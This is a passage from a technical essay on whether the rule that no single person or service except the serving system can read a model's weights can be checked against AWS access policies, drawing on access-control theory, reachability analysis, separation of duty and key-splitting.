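Every verdict in that table concerns policies as they stand. Some of the requests that policies allow, however, change what a principal can do next. A proof that Ben can't download the weights under today's policies doesn't cover the policies that he may put in their place. The wider question is one of *reachability*: whether a principal can come to hold some access through a series of steps that current policies permit. Three kinds of step matter for the weights:

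- A principal can take on another role. Someone who may act as Serve can read the weights, even if their own policies grant neither GetObject nor Decrypt.
- A principal can edit a policy, and the edit can grant new access to anyone, including the editor.
- A principal can have an authorised service copy data. If a backup service may read the weights bucket and write to an archive, anyone who can read the archive can get the encrypted file without any permission on the bucket.

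Assuming a role doesn't change any policies, so a program can follow every chain of roles through a fixed graph. Editing a policy is harder to analyse because it can change which steps are permitted next. Copying data changes no permissions, so a check that tracks only permissions misses it.

### One permitted edit

Suppose an engineer proposes to let Ben edit the weights bucket's policy, so that he can keep its network conditions up to date. Ben can already decrypt. The developer checks that he lacks GetObject on the bucket, and the check passes, even if it combines every policy that applies to him. Yet these steps are now open to him:

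```
Ben has: Decrypt, permission to edit the bucket's policy
      |
      |  Ben adds a statement that allows him GetObject
      v
Ben has: Decrypt, permission to edit the bucket's policy, GetObject
      |
      |  Ben downloads the file and decrypts it
      v
Ben can read the weights alone
```

Ben can give himself download access without anyone else's help by editing the bucket's policy. He and the bucket belong to the same account, so his own policy doesn't have to change. An explicit deny in the bucket's policy wouldn't stop him, because he could delete it in the same edit, but a deny in a service control policy that he can't edit would stop him.

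CheckNoNewAccess, run on Ben's own policy, should report that the change grants new access. But it would do the same for a harmless permission, so a reviewer would still have to recognise that being able to edit this particular policy lets Ben gain access to the weights. The problem is that the invariant "Ben lacks GetObject" is true in the first state of the graph but false in the second. The developer needs an invariant that is true in every state Ben can reach.

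### Why no program can decide every case

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) first formulated this problem precisely in *Protection in Operating Systems*. They represent a system as an access matrix, a table with a row for each principal and a column for each object, which can be a file or another principal. Each cell lists the rights that the principal has over the object.

The matrix changes only through commands. A command tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells and then carries out a fixed list of operations. Each operation enters or deletes one right, or creates or destroys one principal or object. In one of the paper's examples, the owner of a file may confer any right except ownership on anyone, including the owner. Ben's power over the bucket's policy has the same form:

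```
command ALLOW_DOWNLOAD(editor, friend, bucket)
  if edit in (editor, bucket)
  then enter GetObject into (friend, bucket)
end
```

Ben can name himself as both editor and friend.

A starting matrix is *safe* for a right if no sequence of commands can enter that right into a cell that lacked it. Almost every useful system is unsafe by this definition, because an owner can always give a right away. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend deleting trusted principals from the matrix before testing it. For the weights, the developer would delete the administrators it trusts and then test whether anyone else can obtain GetObject.

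Harrison and colleagues prove that safety is undecidable in general, which means no program can give the right answer for every system. Their proof uses the Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. No program can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever enter its final state. For any such machine, they show how to build an access matrix whose commands imitate it.

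Each cell of the tape becomes a principal, which owns the principal for the next cell. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the principal has over itself. The principal for the cell under the machine's head also has a right that represents the machine's current state. Suppose the tape reads W, X, Y, Z, the head is on the second cell, and the machine is in state q. When the machine reads X in state q, its rules tell it to write Y, move left and enter state p.

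| Principal | Owns | Rights over itself before | Rights over itself after |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | s₂ | W | W, p |
| s₂ | s₃ | X, q | Y |
| s₃ | s₄ | Y | Y |
| s₄ | none | Z, end | Z, end |

The command for this rule checks that s₁ owns s₂ and that s₂ has the rights X and q over itself. It then replaces those two rights with Y and gives s₁ the right p over itself. If the head moves past the last cell, another command creates a new principal and moves the "end" marker to it. At most one command can apply at any time, so the changes to the matrix match the machine's moves exactly.

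The right that represents the final state therefore appears in the matrix only if the machine enters that state. A program that could decide safety for every matrix could also decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no program can do. Harrison and colleagues add that even for some fixed set of commands, no program can decide safety from every starting matrix.

Proofs about particular systems are still possible despite the theorem. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* describes a small system in which a file's owner can grant the right to read it only if the owner already has that right. Nobody has the right at the start, so nobody can ever get it, no matter how many principals and files the commands create.

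Tripunitara and Li also correct two errors in the 1976 paper. The original definition counts a right as leaking whenever it enters a cell that lacked it immediately beforehand, so if Ana loses GetObject and gets it back, that is a leak. One error is that the original proof about a restricted class of systems did not cover such cases. Tripunitara and Li repair the proof and instead define safety by comparison with the starting state. They show that even the narrow question a developer would ask, whether a given principal can obtain a given right over a given object, is undecidable in general.

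### Removing creation, combination or deletion

Commands can imitate a Turing machine only if they can create principals without limit, to extend the tape, and make several changes at once, to keep the symbol, the state and the head's position consistent.

If no command can create principals or objects, the matrix can take only finitely many forms, and a program could in principle explore them all. But a matrix with ten principals, ten objects and four rights can take 2⁴⁰⁰ forms. Harrison and colleagues prove that deciding safety without creation is PSPACE-complete, like the containment problem that Zelkova solves. They note that every real system limits the number of objects, so safety is decidable in practice, but this limit alone doesn't make safety easy to decide.

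If each command performs only one operation, safety is decidable even if commands can create new objects. When the commands are part of the input, the problem is NP-complete, so a program can quickly check whether a given sequence of steps leaks a right, but no known method always finds such a sequence quickly. Harrison and colleagues admit that such systems are unrealistic. For example, a single command can't both create a file and record its owner.

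Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, reports a later result by Harrison and Ruzzo that safety remains undecidable without deletion, when access can only grow, even if each command tests for at most two rights. Without deletion, safety becomes decidable if each command tests for only one right.

### Take and grant

The take-grant model represents principals and objects as points in a graph, where an arrow from x to y is labeled with the rights that x has over y. It allows unlimited creation of points but fixes the rules by which rights can move, whereas Harrison and colleagues let a system's designer write any commands.

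| Rule | What principal x can do |
|---|---|
| take | if x has the take right over y, acquire any right that y has |
| grant | if x has the grant right over y, give y any right that x has |
| create | create a new principal or object and receive any rights over it |
| remove | give up rights that x has |

Suppose Ana has the take right over Ben, while Ben has no rights over Ana. Ana can acquire Ben's rights directly. Her own rights can also reach Ben if the two cooperate:

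1. Ben creates an object and gives himself the take and grant rights over it.
2. Ana takes from Ben the grant right over this object.
3. Ana grants the object her right to download the weights.
4. Ben takes that right from the object.

The direction of a take or grant arrow therefore doesn't matter between cooperating principals. Whether a right can pass from one to the other depends on whether a suitable path connects them. Direction matters only on paths that run through passive objects, such as files. A program can test for a suitable path in time proportional to the size of the graph, no matter how many new objects the principals might create. Lipton and Snyder published the original algorithm in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (1977).

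The test assumes that everyone cooperates, which is too pessimistic for a developer who trusts Ana. Bishop also describes a test for theft, where someone gains a right even though nobody who held it at the start grants it to anyone. This test runs in linear time too.

Taking on a role in AWS resembles the take rule, because whoever acts as Serve can do what Serve can do. Editing a policy fits the rule less well, because Ben can grant himself GetObject without already having it or taking it from someone who does. A modeller can work around this by adding an imaginary bucket administrator who has every right over the bucket and giving Ben the take right over that administrator.

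### Information that moves without permissions

Bishop's paper also covers information that passes through an intermediary. If Ana shows Ben a document that he may not open, he learns its contents, although his permissions stay the same. The model handles this with a second set of rules, which add dotted arrows for possible flows of information. Two of these rules are enough to analyse the backup service:

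- *Post*: if x can read an object and y can write to it, then x can in effect read from y.
- *Spy*: if x can read from y, and y can read z, then x can in effect read z.

Suppose the backup service can read the weights bucket and write to the archive, and Ben can read the archive. By the post rule, Ben can in effect read from the backup service. By the spy rule, he can then in effect read the weights bucket. The file is still encrypted, but Ben has permission to decrypt it, so he can read the weights without ever having GetObject on the weights bucket and without anyone editing a policy.

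The dotted arrows show where information could flow. The graph does not record whether the service actually copies the weights, so the model treats every possible flow as actual. This is appropriate for a secrecy rule, but it produces false alarms when a service's code would never copy the file.

### Who may assign whom to a role

Large organisations usually attach permissions to roles and assign people to the roles. Li and Tripunitara's *Security Analysis in Role-Based Access Control* cites a case study of a bank with around 40,000 users and 1,300 roles, too many for one security officer to administer. Such organisations let many administrators assign roles, and each administrator may be only partly trustworthy.

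Li and Tripunitara treat the system as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and ask whether a statement holds in some reachable state or in all of them. Their main types of query apply directly to the weights.

| Query | Example |
|---|---|
| Simple safety | Could Ben ever download the weights? |
| Bounded safety | Will nobody except Ana and Serve ever be able to download them? |
| Mutual exclusion | Will the groups who can download and decrypt never share a member? |
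| Availability | Will Serve always be able to download them? |
| Containment | Will everyone who can download them always be a custodian? |

For two classes of administrative rules, Li and Tripunitara give an efficient method for answering all of these questions except containment. The first four compare a changing group with something fixed, such as a named user, a list of users or the empty set. Containment compares two groups that can both change.

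Jha, Li and colleagues study richer rules in *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*. An administrator may assign a user to a role only if the user already has certain roles and lacks others, and a user cannot hold both roles in certain pairs. Under these rules, even determining whether a given user can obtain a given role is PSPACE-complete. *Policy analysis for Administrative Role-Based Access Control* (2011) gives the same result for reachability and connects this analysis to AI planning, in which a program searches for a series of actions that leads to a goal.

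Rules that require the absence of a role make the search harder, because a user may have to lose one role before gaining another. In Jha and colleagues' example, a bank forbids anyone to be both a loan officer and a cashier, so a loan officer can become a cashier only after an administrator removes the first role. If only one administrator can remove it, and the bank trusts that administrator not to, the loan officer can never become a cashier. With rules like these, a program has to consider the order of steps. If steps only added access and never depended on its absence, the program could apply every available step until nothing changed.

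The complexity results vary widely with the rules:

| System | Difficulty of deciding whether access can leak |
|---|---|
| Harrison and colleagues' commands, unrestricted | undecidable |
| The same commands without creation | PSPACE-complete |
| The same commands with one operation each | NP-complete |
| Take-grant | linear time |
| Li and Tripunitara's two classes | efficient, except for containment |
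| Jha and colleagues' role rules | PSPACE-complete, with easier special cases |

Some of the special cases in the last row are NP-complete, and two can be solved in polynomial time. Jha and colleagues observe that one of these two covers the administrative scheme in Oracle's database system.

### Do cloud permissions satisfy the restrictions?

A cloud account as a whole satisfies none of these restrictions. Principals with the right permissions can create new roles, so the set of roles is not fixed in advance. They can also write any policy the language allows, including deny statements that take access away, so they can change access in many more ways than the take and grant rules permit. Limits on the number and size of an account's policies make the number of states finite, but there are still too many to explore one by one.

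Jha and colleagues also assume that ordinary role assignments never change who the administrators are, and that only trusted users change a role's permissions. Ben's edit breaks the second assumption because it changes what the policies permit, and the developer does not trust Ben with the weights. If he could also edit the policies attached to other users, he could create new administrators, which would break the first assumption.

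One of two ways to avoid searching through all future policies is to check every edit before it takes effect. Jha and colleagues assume that their trusted users change permissions only after confirming that the change preserves the desired security properties. Suppose the current policies satisfy the limit "only Ana and Serve may download the weights", and no edit that breaks this limit can take effect. The limit then holds after any number of edits, by the same reasoning that proves Tripunitara and Li's small system safe. Ben could still propose the statement that allows him GetObject, but it would fail the check.

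This argument works only if the check covers every policy that could grant the access and Ben can't switch the check off. The invariant must also account for roles and copying, because neither involves editing a policy. For example, an invariant that Ben lacks GetObject is too weak if he is allowed to assume Serve's role.

The other approach is to treat permission to edit a policy as equivalent to having all the access the policy could grant. Under this rule, Ben has GetObject as soon as he may edit the bucket's policy, so the check rejects the engineer's original proposal. The analysis can add an arrow from Ben to everything he could grant himself and search a finite graph, without considering future policies. Creating a new role adds no access as long as the graph already gives its creator everything the role could receive.

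A complete graph of this kind includes every path made of edits, but it raises false alarms. It would report an editor even if every change the editor makes must pass a check, or if a service control policy would deny the new access. It would also report the account's administrators, who can edit almost anything. The developer would have to remove the administrators it trusts from the graph, as Harrison and colleagues recommend, and protect their accounts by other means.

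### Searching for chains across AWS

Amazon uses a finite graph in Security Invariants, an internal tool that examines new AWS services before launch. In *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning*, Xu, Guo and colleagues illustrate the problem with three roles. The first role can take on the second, the second can take on the third, and the third can attach policies to the first. A principal that starts in the first role can therefore reach the third and use it to give the first role any permission. Xu and colleagues treat the ability to edit one's own permissions as a violation in itself, so the tool doesn't have to work out which permissions the principal would choose.

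The tool works in four stages:

1. A scanner records the current state of every resource in the accounts under review.
2. Another component builds a graph in which resources are points and their relationships are arrows.
3. Zelkova determines which arrows the access policies permit, such as whether one role may take on another.
4. Apache Jena, an open-source reasoning program, searches the graph for patterns that break Amazon's security rules.

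A solver can reason exactly about the conditions, wildcards and deny statements that decide whether a single arrow exists. Ordinary graph search can then find chains of arrows. But a mistake about one arrow can make the search miss a real chain or report one that doesn't exist. An arrow that depends on several policies needs the kind of joint analysis that Barnett and colleagues developed.

Xu and colleagues report that the tool can analyse more than 600 million resources in 24 hours. They sampled 690 reviews from one day and found that review time grew roughly in proportion to the number of resources. Of the twelve reviews they describe in detail, the fastest took about five minutes for 1,400 resources and the slowest more than twelve hours for about 457,000. A full scan of a large organisation would therefore be too slow to run before each routine edit.

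The engineers who build a service must fix each problem the tool finds or show that it causes no insecurity. They marked 7.0% of findings as not useful:

| Reason | Share of all findings |
|---|---|
| Another control already removed the risk | 5.2% |
| The resource was only for testing | 1.7% |
| The tool was wrong | 0.1% |

These are low rates for a security scanner, but they cover more than a hundred checks per review, including simple ones for missing encryption or logging. Xu and colleagues don't give a separate rate for chains of permissions, which are harder to judge. The rates also cover only problems the tool reported, so they don't measure how many chains it missed.

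The tool scans existing resources, so it would find Ben's path to the weights only after the engineer had given him permission to edit the policy. That is early enough for a service that hasn't launched. A developer whose bucket already holds the weights would need to run the same search on a copy of the graph that includes the proposed change.

### Following data through intermediaries

*Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (Ceragioli, Galletta and Lunati, 2026) analyzes information flow between devices such as locks, sensors and light bulbs. The devices communicate through AWS by publishing messages on named topics and subscribing to others, and access policies control which topics each device may use. The paper's open-source tool, IoT:Poker, determines whether information from one device can reach another, directly or through other devices.

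For each pair of certificates, the credentials that devices use to connect, the tool uses the solver cvc5 to look for a topic that a device with the first certificate may publish to and a device with the second may receive from. If such a topic exists, the tool links the devices that hold those certificates in a graph. It then searches the graph for longer routes.

Ceragioli and colleagues tested IoT:Poker on a model of a smart building with 17 devices. Information about a first-floor lock was supposed to stay within that floor's access system, but the tool found a route from the lock to a presence sensor and then to a light bulb on the second floor. Each bulb's policy let it subscribe to a topic ending in the bulb's name, but the bulb could set its own name. A bulb named `#`, which the messaging system treats as a wildcard, could receive messages meant for other bulbs.

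Two other checks on the building passed. One confirmed that the first-floor access system and the elevator couldn't exchange information, and the other confirmed that only the fire alarm system could influence the elevator.

The researchers prove that IoT:Poker's graph contains a route exactly when their model of the messaging system permits one, so the analysis is sound and complete within that model. To test its speed, they randomly assigned 258 real policies to simulated devices. Building the graph took less than 64 seconds, and answering a thousand queries then took less than a tenth of a second. The solver quickly ruled out communication for 90.4% of pairs, and only 2.5% needed the slowest method.

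Ceragioli and colleagues assume that an attacker can take over a device and make it send anything its policy allows, so they don't analyse the device's software. The verdict therefore still holds if the software changes, but the tool can report routes that the devices would never use in normal operation. The evaluation gives no false-alarm rate for working systems. The tool also analyses only one set of policies at a time, and the researchers leave the effects of a policy update to future work.

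The method could be adapted to the weights by treating buckets as topics and services as devices. The graph would have an arrow from each service to every bucket it can write to, and from each bucket to every service and person who can read it. It would contain a route from the weights through the backup service to Ben, and another through Serve to every customer, because Serve reads the weights and sends out the model's answers. The developer can't remove the second route without closing its product, so it would have to exempt Serve from the rule and find some other assurance that Serve's software sends out only answers and never the weights.

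## Can "no single principal can read the weights" be written as a checkable rule?

The developer's rule, "no single principal except Serve can read the weights", could mean at least four things, and a program needs different information to check each. In the table below, G(p) means principal p can perform GetObject on the weights, and D(p) means p can perform Decrypt with the weights' key. Each formula describes a violation, so a rule holds when nothing makes its formula true.

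| Rule | Meaning | Formula for a violation |
|---|---|---|
| List rule | nobody outside a named list may download the weights | G(p), and p is not in {Ana, Serve} |
| Pair rule | nobody except Serve holds both permissions | G(p) and D(p), and p ≠ Serve |
| Path rule | nobody except Serve can come to hold both | after some permitted steps by p alone, G(p) and D(p), and p ≠ Serve |
| Person rule | no human can come to use both, under any identities | after some permitted steps by identities that human h can use, G(p) and D(q), where h can use p and q |

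The person rule has no exception for Serve, because a human who can act as Serve can read the weights. In the rule's formula, p and q may be the same principal.

One change can break some of these rules but not others. Carl, in the first row below, is a new engineer with no other access.

| Change | List | Pair | Path | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl may download the weights | broken | holds | holds | holds |
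| Ana may also decrypt | holds | broken | broken | broken |
| Ben may edit the bucket's policy | holds | holds | broken | broken |
| Ana learns Ben's password while he is on leave | holds | holds | holds | broken |

No policy changes at all in the last row.

### Two lists instead of one

The list rule concerns one request at a time, so it fits the developer's existing reference policy for the bucket, which lets only Ana and Serve download the weights. As the second row shows, this bound doesn't stop Ana from gaining permission to decrypt. The developer can add a bound for the key that lets only Ben and Serve decrypt. Serve is the only principal on both lists, so if both bounds hold, nobody else can have both permissions. Two ordinary containment checks are therefore enough to establish the pair rule.

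The two lists are less flexible than the pair rule. They reject Carl, whom the pair rule would allow, until someone adds him to the list of downloaders. For a file as valuable as the weights, having to edit a list before anyone new can download it is probably an advantage.

A bound on the bucket's policy is not enough, because Carl's own policy could allow the download without any change to the bucket's policy. The developer therefore adds a statement to the bucket's policy that explicitly denies GetObject on the weights to every principal except Ana and Serve. In February 2025 AWS updated its advice on restricting a bucket to one role and recommended identifying the role by the condition key `aws:PrincipalArn`, which contains the role's resource name, instead of `aws:userid`.

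To prove that this deny statement is wide enough, the developer can analyse a modified copy of the policy that keeps every deny statement but replaces all the allow statements with one that allows everything. If the copy allows no request outside the bound, then the deny statements cover every such request, and no allow statement in any other policy can override them. The developer never attaches the copy to a bucket. The same method works for the key's policy.

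### Two requests by the same principal

Without fixed lists, a containment check can't express the pair rule. Suppose the developer would accept a policy that lets Ana only download, and another that lets her only decrypt. A bound that accepts both policies must contain both requests, so it also accepts the dangerous policy that lets her do both. The developer can only prevent this with a bound that rejects at least one of the harmless policies.

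The pair rule is about two requests that share a principal. A solver can check it if the formula includes two copies of the request's variables:

```
allow(r1) and allow(r2)
and action(r1) = GetObject and resource(r1) is in the weights bucket
and action(r2) = Decrypt   and resource(r2) is the weights key
and principal(r1) = principal(r2)
and principal(r1) is not Serve
```

Here "allow" has to mean the combined result of every policy that applies, as in Barnett and colleagues' model. If the formula is satisfiable, the counterexample is two requests instead of one, such as Ana's download and decryption requests.

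The two requests must have separate contexts. Suppose the policies let Ana download only from the office and decrypt only from home. No single context satisfies both conditions, so a formula with one shared context would be unsatisfiable and the check would pass. But Ana can download the file at work, carry it home on a laptop and decrypt it there.

None of Access Analyzer's three custom checks can test a rule that involves two requests. A customer who knows every principal can get a similar answer by listing who can download the weights and who can decrypt them, then looking for names on both lists. For 300 principals, that would take less than two minutes at the median speed Barnett and colleagues report for their internal tool.

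### Halves held at different times

Checking the path rule requires the reachability analysis that finds Ben's path through the bucket's policy. Even that analysis starts from the current policies, so it can miss access that a principal used to have.

*On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (Li, Tripunitara and Bizri) gives an example from purchasing. Bob orders goods. His employer then replaces his permission to order with permission to authorise payments, and he authorises payment for his own order. Bob never has both permissions at once, so a check of his permissions at any single moment would pass.

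The same thing can happen with the weights if Ana downloads the encrypted file in March, then changes jobs in April, losing GetObject and gaining Decrypt. The pair rule holds throughout, but she can now decrypt her March copy. To prevent this, the developer could record everyone who has ever been able to download the weights and refuse to give any of them Decrypt. Alternatively, before Ana's move, it could re-encrypt the weights under a new key and disable the old one, which makes her copy useless. For purchasing, Li and colleagues similarly suggest cancelling every open order that involves a permission before revoking that permission.

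### How many people it takes

*Separation of duty* is the requirement that a sensitive task take more than one person. Li and colleagues trace it from the "two-man rule" in banks and the military to the computer scientist Roger Needham. In 1973 he argued for mechanisms that need two keys, because then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to expose the protected information.

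The *static* form of separation of duty limits the permissions people hold. Li and colleagues write it as

ssod⟨{p₁, …, pₙ}, k⟩

where p₁ to pₙ are the permissions that the task requires and k is the smallest number of users who may hold all of them between them. The rule is satisfied if, for every choice of k − 1 users,

permissions(u₁) ∪ … ∪ permissions(uₖ₋₁) does not contain all of {p₁, …, pₙ}

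For the weights, the rule is ssod⟨{GetObject, Decrypt}, 2⟩, which is the pair rule without its exception for Serve.

We can also check the rule by finding the smallest *coalition*, or set of principals who pool their permissions, that can read the weights. The rule holds when this coalition has at least k members. The coalitions in the table leave out Serve, the root user and the trusted administrators, because any one of them could read the weights alone.

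| Situation | Ana | Ben | Smallest coalition | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | GetObject | Decrypt | Ana and Ben | 2 |
| Ben may edit the bucket's policy, counting only permissions held now | GetObject | Decrypt | Ana and Ben | 2 |
| The same, counting what each can reach alone | GetObject | Decrypt, GetObject | Ben | 1 |

Ben's new right halves the number of people who would have to be dishonest, and a count of current permissions doesn't show it.

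An analysis of larger coalitions has to let the members take turns, because combining what each can reach alone could miss some access. Suppose Carl can write new policies but can't attach them to anyone, and Dee can attach the developer's policies to Ben but can't write any. If no existing policy allows the download, neither Carl nor Dee alone can give Ben GetObject, but Carl can write a policy that allows it and Dee can then attach it. The developer's rule avoids this complication because it only has to rule out coalitions of one.

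Li and colleagues' definition also requires k to be at most n, because n users are always enough to hold n permissions. A task that needs only one permission can't be divided between users. Permission to take on the Serve role is enough on its own to read the weights, since anyone who has it can do everything Serve can. The developer could make sure that no human has that permission, or split taking on the role into steps that different people must carry out.

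### Why the general problem is hard

Li and colleagues prove that checking static separation of duty is coNP-complete. When the rule fails, naming the k − 1 users gives a short proof, which a program can check by adding up their permissions. No comparably short proof is known to exist for every case where the rule holds, and no known method of checking the rule is always fast.

Their proof uses the set covering problem, in which the task is to cover a collection of elements with a limited number of given subsets. Any instance of that problem translates into a separation of duty check:

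| Set covering | Separation of duty |
|---|---|
| an element to cover | a permission that the task requires |
| an available subset | a user who holds exactly those permissions |
| a budget of B subsets | a team of B users, with k = B + 1 |

B subsets cover every element exactly when the B corresponding users together hold every permission, which the rule forbids. A fast method for checking separation of duty would therefore also give a fast method for set covering, and computer scientists have not found one.

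The difficulty comes from the number of possible teams. With 1,000 users, a program needs to check only 1,000 individuals when k = 2, but 499,500 pairs when k = 3 and about 41 billion teams of four when k = 5. Li and colleagues note that the running time of a straightforward method grows exponentially only in k. When k = 2, it grows in proportion to the number of users times the combined number of roles and permissions.

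Another reason the developer's rule is easy to check is that it involves only two permissions, so every user has one of four combinations: neither, only GetObject, only Decrypt, or both. A program can treat all users with the same combination alike, however many there are. So the theorem is no obstacle to checking who can read the weights. The hard parts are working out effective permissions and following the steps that could change them.

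The worst cases can occur in practice when the rules are more complicated. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) study safety in next-generation access control, a model based on attributes of users and resources. They show that this problem is also coNP-complete under mild assumptions and present an algorithm much faster than brute force. But the algorithm still performs close to its worst case on real-world examples of mutually exclusive attributes, which no user may hold together.

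### Mutually exclusive roles are a substitute for the rule

Many organisations enforce separation of duty through roles that no user may hold together. The developer could create a Downloader role with GetObject and a Decryptor role with Decrypt, then forbid any user from holding both. This rule is easy to check because each check involves only one user's roles.

Li and colleagues warn against confusing the restriction with its purpose. Suppose an engineer adds Decrypt to the Downloader role to fix an urgent problem. Every downloader can now read the weights alone, but a check that tests only the restriction will still pass because nobody has both roles.

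Someone therefore has to verify that the exclusive roles guarantee the rule, given the permissions each role contains. This too is coNP-complete, even in the simplest case, where the restrictions apply to pairs of roles and the rule only forbids any one user from holding every permission. But the problem translates naturally into true-or-false logic, and Li and colleagues point to solvers for it that work well in practice. Once a program has verified the restrictions, people can move between roles freely as long as they respect them. Only a change to a role's permissions requires a new verification.

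### One person, several identities

So far, "user" and "principal" have meant the same thing. Checking the person rule requires knowing which people can use which principals, and access policies don't contain that information. A policy can name the users `ana` and `ana-test`, but it doesn't show that both belong to Ana.

Some of the missing facts are available elsewhere. In August 2026, AWS launched account access manager, which lets administrators assign the roles in their AWS accounts to employees and groups listed in IAM Identity Center, AWS's directory of workforce users (AWS, 2026). A program could read those assignments, combine the permissions of all the roles each employee can use, and apply the pair rule to employees instead of principals.

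The check has to combine the permissions of all the roles an employee can use, even if the employee can use only one at a time. Li and colleagues criticise restrictions that only prevent someone from activating two roles in the same session, because a user can complete the first half of a task with one role, then start a new session and finish it with the other. Ana, for example, could use Downloader in one session and Decryptor in the next.

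A directory still misses some of the identities a person can use. Ana might have an old user account that nobody linked to her employee record, or know Ben's password. The developer can reduce this risk by deleting accounts without an owner and requiring a physical security key at each login, but a proof of the person rule always depends on the assumption that the directory is accurate. If the developer states this assumption beside the result, as "no employee can read the weights alone if only the people recorded here can use each identity", a reviewer at least knows what to verify by other means.

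### Agents that act for people

AI agents make this problem more pressing because each employee may use several of them. In December 2026 AWS introduced a preview of separate identities for agents and other software. According to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*, these identities let an organisation tell apart agents that share an AWS role. AWS assigns each identity using attestation information, which is evidence about the software from the service that runs it. Organisations can refer to the identities in access policies and trace actions in AWS's logs to individual agents. The preview covers software on AWS's Elastic Kubernetes Service and Bedrock AgentCore. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that every agent and sub-agent will receive an identity.

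Separate identities for agents make the list rule more precise. If ten agents share one role, a policy that names the role gives all ten the same access. If each has its own identity, the policy can let one download a file and refuse the other nine. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) points out that it was unclear at launch how the new identities would fit with existing roles.

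But the new identities don't help with the person rule and could make a simple count misleading. Suppose Ana can download the weights and her agent can decrypt them. Each principal holds one permission, so the pair rule is satisfied and the smallest coalition appears to have two members, even though the agent takes instructions from Ana.

AWS recommends a principle that would prevent this. Its chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote in November 2026 that an agent working for an employee should inherit at most that employee's permissions, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). If the agent's permissions are a subset of Ana's, adding them to hers gives exactly the permissions she already has, so the developer could check Ana alone, no matter how many agents she runs. The subset condition is itself an invariant, which a containment check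 could test with the agent's policy as the proposal and Ana's as the bound.

Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes an AWS design in which sales and finance employees share an agent. Each request identifies the employee who made it, and the service that holds the data refuses anything outside that employee's permissions, so manipulating the agent doesn't change what the service will release. But if Ana and Ben shared such an agent, it could use only legitimate requests to download the weights in Ana's session and decrypt them in Ben's. To keep their permissions separate, the developer would also have to stop the agent from carrying data between sessions.

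Sometimes the developer needs to know whether an employee or an agent made a request with the employee's own login. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) shows how to record this in AWS's logs for agents on engineers' laptops. Coding agents leave session identifiers in the settings of programs they start, and the organisation's login system can pass that information to AWS. Steele assumes that agents generally don't try to hide, which is reasonable when investigating who deleted a bucket but a weak basis for stopping a dishonest engineer. For separation of duty, Ana and the agent on her laptop count as one person anyway.

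### When only Serve may decrypt

The simplest way to keep people from combining the two permissions is to give Decrypt to no person at all. If the developer takes it away from Ben, Serve is the only principal that can decrypt the weights, and the rule becomes:

1. Only Serve may decrypt the weights.
2. Nobody alone can change Serve's code, its policies or the key's policy.

A reference policy for the key can express the first part by listing only Serve. The second part applies a form of the person rule to changes instead of reading. This is needed because someone who controls Serve doesn't need Decrypt.

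| What a person might change | How it could expose the weights |
|---|---|
| Serve's code | a new version copies the decrypted weights to another location |
| the policy that determines who may act as Serve | the person takes on the role and decrypts the weights |
| the other policies attached to Serve | Serve gains permission to write to a public bucket, and a flaw in its code does the rest |
| the key's policy | the person adds themselves as a principal who may decrypt |

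Access to Serve's machines belongs with the first row, since an engineer who can run commands on them can read the weights from memory. The table also extends beyond AWS, because Serve's code probably comes from a repository with its own permissions. An AWS policy can control who deploys a program but not who wrote or approved it.

Under this rule, the developer no longer cares much who can download the encrypted file. If Ana lost a laptop with a copy on it, the finder would still need the key. Limiting how many principals can decrypt the file makes its security depend less on the policies of every bucket, backup and archive where a copy might end up.

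### Why two approvals are hard to express in a policy

The second part of the rule says that no one person can change certain things alone, but people still need a way to change them. Usually one employee proposes a change and another approves it. Li and colleagues call this *dynamic* separation of duty. The system records who carried out each step of a task and stops that user from carrying out another step of the same task. For example, Ana may propose one change and approve a different one, but she can't approve her own.

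An access policy has no such record. When someone replaces the key's policy, AWS receives one request, PutKeyPolicy, from one principal. The result of evaluating the policy depends only on that request and its context. Ben gave his approval earlier, perhaps in a different system, so it can't affect the result unless something makes it part of the request or changes who can send the request. There are several ways to do this, and each requires a different assumption in the proof.

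A policy can use a condition key to require approval by two people. After they approve a change, a trusted system gives the principal a temporary tag such as `approved = yes`, and the policy allows PutKeyPolicy only if the tag is present. A solver can prove that every successful PutKeyPolicy request carries the tag. It can't prove that two people approved, so the developer must also prove that no one can set the tag alone. The tag also isn't tied to a specific change, because AWS's policy language can't compare the approved text with the text in the request. Ana could get approval for a harmless edit and submit a different one while the tag is valid.

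**An approval service**, called Gatekeeper here, can be the only program to which the developer gives PutKeyPolicy. It stores each proposed policy, waits for two approvals and then submits exactly the text that people approved. A containment check can prove that only Gatekeeper may change the key's policy. Gatekeeper's code now enforces the two-person requirement, so its code and its own policies need the same protection as Serve's. Changes to them can go through Gatekeeper too, which protects them as long as the first version was sound. Gatekeeper must also identify people correctly, or Ana could approve her own proposal through a second account or an agent.

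**Hardware attestation.** A chip in the server computes a fingerprint of the software that starts on it and signs the result. The key service releases the key only if the fingerprint matches an approved value in the key's policy. If an engineer changes Serve's code without approval, the fingerprint changes and the altered program can't decrypt anything. If no one can change the approved value alone, the developer no longer has to trust every system that helps build or deploy Serve. Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is safe. The agent identities that AWS previewed also rely on attestation, but identifying a workload reveals altered code only if the evidence includes a fingerprint of that code.

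**Split keys.** The developer splits the key into two halves that are useless on their own. For a four-bit key, 1011, it might choose the random half 0110 and compute the other half, 1101, by writing a 1 wherever the key and the random half differ. Anyone with both halves can recover the key by the same operation. Someone with only one half learns nothing about the key, because all sixteen possible keys remain equally likely. No policy edit can therefore remove the need for two people while different people hold the halves. But Serve needs the whole key whenever it loads the model. If two people must supply the halves every time a server restarts, the developer can't easily run hundreds of servers. Storing both halves in Serve would avoid this, but then anyone who controls Serve has the key.

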